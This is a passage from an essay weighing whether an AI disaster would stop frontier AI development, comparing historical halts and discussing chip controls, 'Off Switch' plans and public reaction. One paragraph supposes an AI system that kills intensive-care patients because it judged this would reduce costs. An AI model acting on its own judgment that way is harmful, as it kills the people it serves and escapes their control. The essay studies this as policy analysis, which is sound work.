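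(0.3 × 0.99) ÷ (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.298,

or 29.8 per cent, which is hardly a change at all.

The absence of any compulsory pause is slightly better evidence. Governments sometimes pause research after accidents that hurt nobody, as the White House did with gain-of-function experiments in 2014. If governments in the more responsive kind of world had a 30 per cent chance of ordering at least a short pause after the summer of 2026, and those in the other kind had no chance, the estimate should fall to 23 per cent. But in 2014 the government was funding the experiments and only had to stop paying. To pause AI development in 2026, it would have had to order private companies that did not need its money to stop work, under laws that do not clearly allow such orders.

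## What would it take for a disaster to halt AI development?

Michael Wooldridge used the passenger airship as his example when he warned that a disaster could kill AI. People have given up other technologies too, sometimes for decades and sometimes without any accident. Comparing those cases with technologies that recovered suggests what else is needed for a disaster to cause a lasting stop.

### Why passenger airships never came back

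On 6 May 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey. Thirty-five of the 97 people aboard and a worker on the ground died, and cinema audiences soon watched the fire on newsreels. Six weeks later the operator retired the older *Graf Zeppelin*, which had flown almost 1.7 million kilometres. Nobody has since run a regular passenger airship service across an ocean.

The *Hindenburg* was filled with hydrogen, which is flammable. The obvious fix was helium, but the United States controlled most of the world's supply and refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. The Zeppelin company finished a sister ship in 1938 and had to fill it with hydrogen, so it never carried commercial passengers. It made 30 flights, many of them for propaganda, and Germany scrapped it and the one other remaining airship in spring 1940.

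Even with helium, airships would have struggled. The *Graf Zeppelin* needed a crew of 36 and had room for only 24 passengers. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic, while Pan American's flying boats, which began carrying passengers on the route in 1939, took about a day. So aeroplanes would probably have ended passenger airships within a few years even without the fire.

Britain gave up airships after its R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, but Germany went on to build the *Hindenburg*.

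### Restraint that lasted for decades

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because it might harm other people. The group wants to learn when such concerns can outweigh large rewards. One of the three cases it has investigated is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. This is much quicker than waiting for them to catch the disease.

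Opponents of challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, often cite the Tuskegee study. In that study, American government researchers left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It was not a challenge trial, since the men were already ill. But after newspapers exposed it in 1972, Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on human subjects. Researchers carried out at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, little more than one a year. The first for COVID-19 began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this delay cost $1–10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

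The review boards explain much of this caution. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well. A board that rejected a challenge trial would never have to face the families of people who died waiting for a vaccine. The scandal had a lasting effect because it put in place officials whose approval every later trial needed.

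Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back geoengineering without a disaster, stopping even small experiments. The best-known form of geoengineering is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost about a thousandth of that. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* notes that it could also shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. Critics say that nobody has shown it to be safe, although the experiments they oppose could help to show whether it is.

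The temptation was smaller than these sums suggest, because most of the benefit of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public. AI Impacts admits it is unclear how much any company could have kept. AI companies, by contrast, charge their customers directly.

There may be many more cases. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes history as full of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidates, but he says many need further analysis. One reader asked whether early electric cars lost to petrol because drivers thought petrol engines more masculine, as the list suggested, or because batteries were poor, in which case it would not be an example of restraint.

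### The cases side by side

The table lists these cases with those from earlier sections, roughly from the longest stop to the shortest. A "rival state" means a hostile government that might gain an advantage by carrying on.

| Case | Clear cause | Substitute | Money at stake | Rival state | Length of stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships | Hydrogen, though not what lit it | Aeroplanes | Little | No | Permanent | Ended |
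| Nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert | Yes | Missiles | None | Yes | Permanent | Flights ended, weapons stayed |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Underground tests | None | Yes | Nearly 3 years, then permanent for the treaty's signatories | Testing moved underground |
| Challenge trials | Yes, in other research | Ordinary trials | Large, mostly for the public | No | About 50 years | Rare |
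| Geoengineering | No disaster | Lower emissions | Large, mostly for the public | No | Decades | Hardly any experiments |
| Reactors in Italy and Germany | Yes, abroad | Coal, imports, later wind and solar | Moderate | No | Since 1987 and 2023 | Closed; Italy is reconsidering |
| New American reactors | Yes | Coal and gas | Little, as orders had dried up | No | Over 30 years | Old reactors kept running |
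| Japanese reactors | Yes | Imported fuel | Large | No | Up to 14 years, longer for some | 15 restarted |
| Gain-of-function research | Disputed | Safer experiments, in part | Little | Weak | US funding suspended since 2025 | Partly banned |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Airbus, after a long wait | Large | No | 20 months | Returned |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, in the factories | Yes, but officials ignored it | Large | No | 13 months | Returned for decades |
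| Gulf drilling | Yes | Oil from elsewhere | Large | No | 4½ to 9 months | Returned |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Human drivers | Large | Weak | 9 months at Uber, none at Waymo | Two companies left, industry grew |
| Boeing 787 | Partly | Other aircraft | Large | No | About 3 months | Returned |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes | Existing models | Very large | Yes | 11 days to several weeks | Mostly resumed |
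| Airliners after 11 September 2001 | Yes, hijackers | None for long trips | Large | No | 2 days | Returned, with public money |
| Reactors in France and South Korea | Yes, abroad | Few | Large | No | None | Kept running |

In nearly every case where a halt lasted, a good substitute was available. Governments that feared a rival gave up two dangerous practices, but only because missiles and underground tests let them keep their nuclear forces. Where work resumed within two years, companies usually stood to lose a lot of money and customers had no easy alternative. Waymo is an exception, since its passengers could have taken an ordinary taxi.

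Some lasting stops followed disasters with a clear cause, but so did some brief ones. A clear cause makes it easier to assign blame, but it also helps engineers see what to repair. The length of a stop may depend more on whether the work needed someone's permission. Reactors and challenge trials needed it, so officials could prolong a stop just by withholding approval.

Seventeen cases prove little, because the five conditions (counting permission), each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and at least 15 of those combinations have no case. The conditions also tend to occur together. A technology with a good substitute usually has less money behind it, so it is hard to tell whether people abandoned airships because aeroplanes were better or because hardly anyone had invested in airships.

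### How far AI meets the conditions

If AI development halted, most customers could make do with the models they already use. But those models would not be enough for a general who fears that an enemy will build a better one, or for an investor whose returns depend on growth.

The other conditions are mostly unfavourable to a halt. AI companies have far more money at stake than Boeing did, the United States and China fear each other, and American developers need no permission to train a model. These conditions could change, for example if the stock market crashed or Congress passed the law that Amodei proposed. If a single accident hurt both Americans and Chinese, the two governments might be more willing to stop together.

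AI Impacts adds two reasons to doubt that AI will follow the older cases. Scientists discouraged geoengineering research while the field was still small, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. A halt to AI may also have less room for failure. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so rules that stop most of them from being built would prevent most of the harm. But if one very powerful AI system could endanger everybody, a halt that most countries obeyed might still fail.

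### Chips and data centres

A halt would be easier to enforce on AI than on most kinds of research, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could restrict new chips by controlling a few factories and suppliers. They could find most of the existing chips in data centres, the largest of which use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. A large training run can last three months or more, which gives inspectors time to notice it.

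Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to know what the chips were doing. AI Impacts observes that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records or some device on the chips.

This kind of control also weakens as AI gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that each year hardware will provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better software will cut the computing needed for a given task to about a third. Together these would make a fixed task at least four times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

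Those figures are for running AI, but training methods have improved at a similar rate. Suppose governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If software kept improving threefold a year, then after four years a developer who obeyed the limit could train a model that would now need

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

times as many operations. To hold capabilities still, governments would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection, until the limit covered machines that many people owned.

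But a halt might slow software progress, since researchers test many new methods on large clusters of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody yet knows how much this matters. Small experiments may not reveal what works in a large model, though researchers can already use very small ones to predict some results. If small experiments are enough, progress could continue on computers that no inspector would notice.

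The same paper points out that if a halt left existing models in use, a company forbidden to train a new model could use its existing ones to develop better training methods, then apply those methods secretly or as soon as the halt ended. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development carried out by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The longer governments wait to impose a halt, the harder it will be for them to allow the use of AI while stopping its development.

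AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. If so, a halt is more likely to work before the dangerous systems exist, because afterwards governments would also have to keep people from copying them.

### Plans made before the disaster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Nate Soares works, wants governments to build the capacity to stop AI development before they decide whether to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for the institute, uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping on demand. It defines a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on building and deploying frontier AI systems until researchers can justify confidence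 that it is safe to resume, which Barnett and Scher think might take decades. That goes further than the halt in this debate, which leaves existing systems in use.

The distinction allows people who disagree about the danger to cooperate. Someone who thinks a halt would be a terrible mistake today can still want governments to be able to impose one in case it becomes necessary. Barnett and Scher argue that an Off Switch would also help against terrorism and threats to national security.

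But they had not designed one. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, some of them very basic, such as which computers governments would have to monitor during a Halt, how to tell that nobody was breaking it, and what governments and companies should do in an emergency. They also ask how to protect trained models and research secrets, since a thief could carry on where a law-abiding developer had stopped. They admit that a Halt would be difficult to put into practice, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

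Barnett and Scher also consider whether countries could slow AI without trust or a treaty by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. That could work while each side can see what the other is building and knows that building it takes a vast number of chips. A frightened government might try this approach after a disaster if diplomacy failed. But Barnett and Scher think this scenario carries a high risk of war and doubt that it would stay stable.

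Chan and colleagues propose narrower tools. Governments would supervise data centres that do automated AI research, and agree emergency procedures with the operators and AI companies, including ways to pause specific research workloads. An official could then stop one company's agents from working on their successors without cutting off hospitals that use the same data centre. They also recommend tools for checking whether countries are keeping to an agreement, limits on how fast capabilities can grow, and emergency plans for a loss of control over AI.

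Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write this proposal, so preparing such powers has some support inside the companies that would be restrained. The paper also warns that a government could abuse the powers, for example by slowing every developer except one it favours.

If officials had adopted these ideas before the imagined Midwest blackout, they could have asked data centre operators on the first day to suspend work on Corvane's next agent. Within a week, they could have extended the order to other companies whose agents shared the same weakness. Without a plan, they would have spent that week finding out which data centres Corvane used and whether any law applied. A prepared pause could still end after ten weeks, as the voluntary one did. But supporters of a longer stop could try to extend it, which is usually easier than persuading a legislature to create a new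 one.

### How people might react

Whether anyone used such powers would depend on how the public and its leaders reacted. In one online exchange, a participant expected that a disaster would not make all known AI laboratories stop research "for even one month", not counting stops forced by something like an internet failure. The other participant put the chance of a month-long stop above 75 per cent and of a year-long stop above 50 per cent, but only if the disaster visibly killed at least a million people in or near the developed world and AI was unambiguously to blame. He proposed treating AI as unambiguously to blame if the leaders of the countries with the main laboratories each said so publicly.

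These are two people's guesses, but the conditions attached to them matter. A million deaths is more than 300 times the toll of the Midwest blackout. If leaders agreed on the cause of only half of such disasters, and nobody stopped development after the others, a 50 per cent chance of a year's stop would fall to 25 per cent. The stop would also be only a pause if development resumed after a year.

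Surveys suggest that many people would accept some restraint on AI development. Genewein and colleagues cite research in which the public strongly supported regulating AI, even when the question described regulation as slowing AI's benefits. They infer that people would give up some progress if AI did obvious harm. They also cite surveys in which a significant share of AI researchers preferred slower progress. But people who support regulation or slower progress don't necessarily support a halt, and opinions given before a disaster are an uncertain guide to what people would demand after one.

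The same researchers write that large, visible accidents could make further steps towards superintelligence "politically, legally or commercially infeasible", even if developers still had the technology and the money. An accident could do this by changing what voters want, how much companies must pay for harm and which tests a model must pass. Even without a ban, several smaller changes could together make the next model unprofitable to build. This view is striking because the researchers work for a frontier developer, but they present it as a possibility and add that economic pressure and international rivalry might override these obstacles.

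Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a disaster will persuade only people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care because it has decided this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She argues that a disaster is an effective warning only if people quickly recognise that it confirms something they already understood about AI, and know what to do next.

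Elmore's own example is the release of ChatGPT, which harmed nobody. She had studied how hard it was supposed to be for a machine to use language, so she saw at once how fast AI was moving, and within months she left her job to campaign. Most people who tried the chatbot lacked that background and did not reach the same conclusion. Nuclear power gives her argument some support, because activists had spent years before Three Mile Island telling Americans what a reactor accident would mean. Still, 3,000 deaths would frighten people even if they had no theory of AI, though they may need one to decide that the answer is to halt AI development rather than make the electricity grid safer.

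David Krueger, an AI researcher, doubts that a disaster is necessary. He thinks comparisons with past accidents are misleading because those accidents did not threaten politicians' own lives, so politicians could wait for them to happen, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone. He expects that if politicians understood this, they would treat AI as they would a possible war. He also thinks that concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses or smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could create enough political will. One of his readers objected that people usually change such beliefs in response to a visceral experience rather than a logical argument, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

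Krueger's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to get rid of them. That supports his view that leaders can take a danger seriously without suffering a disaster at home. But the two countries could not agree on how to disarm. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.
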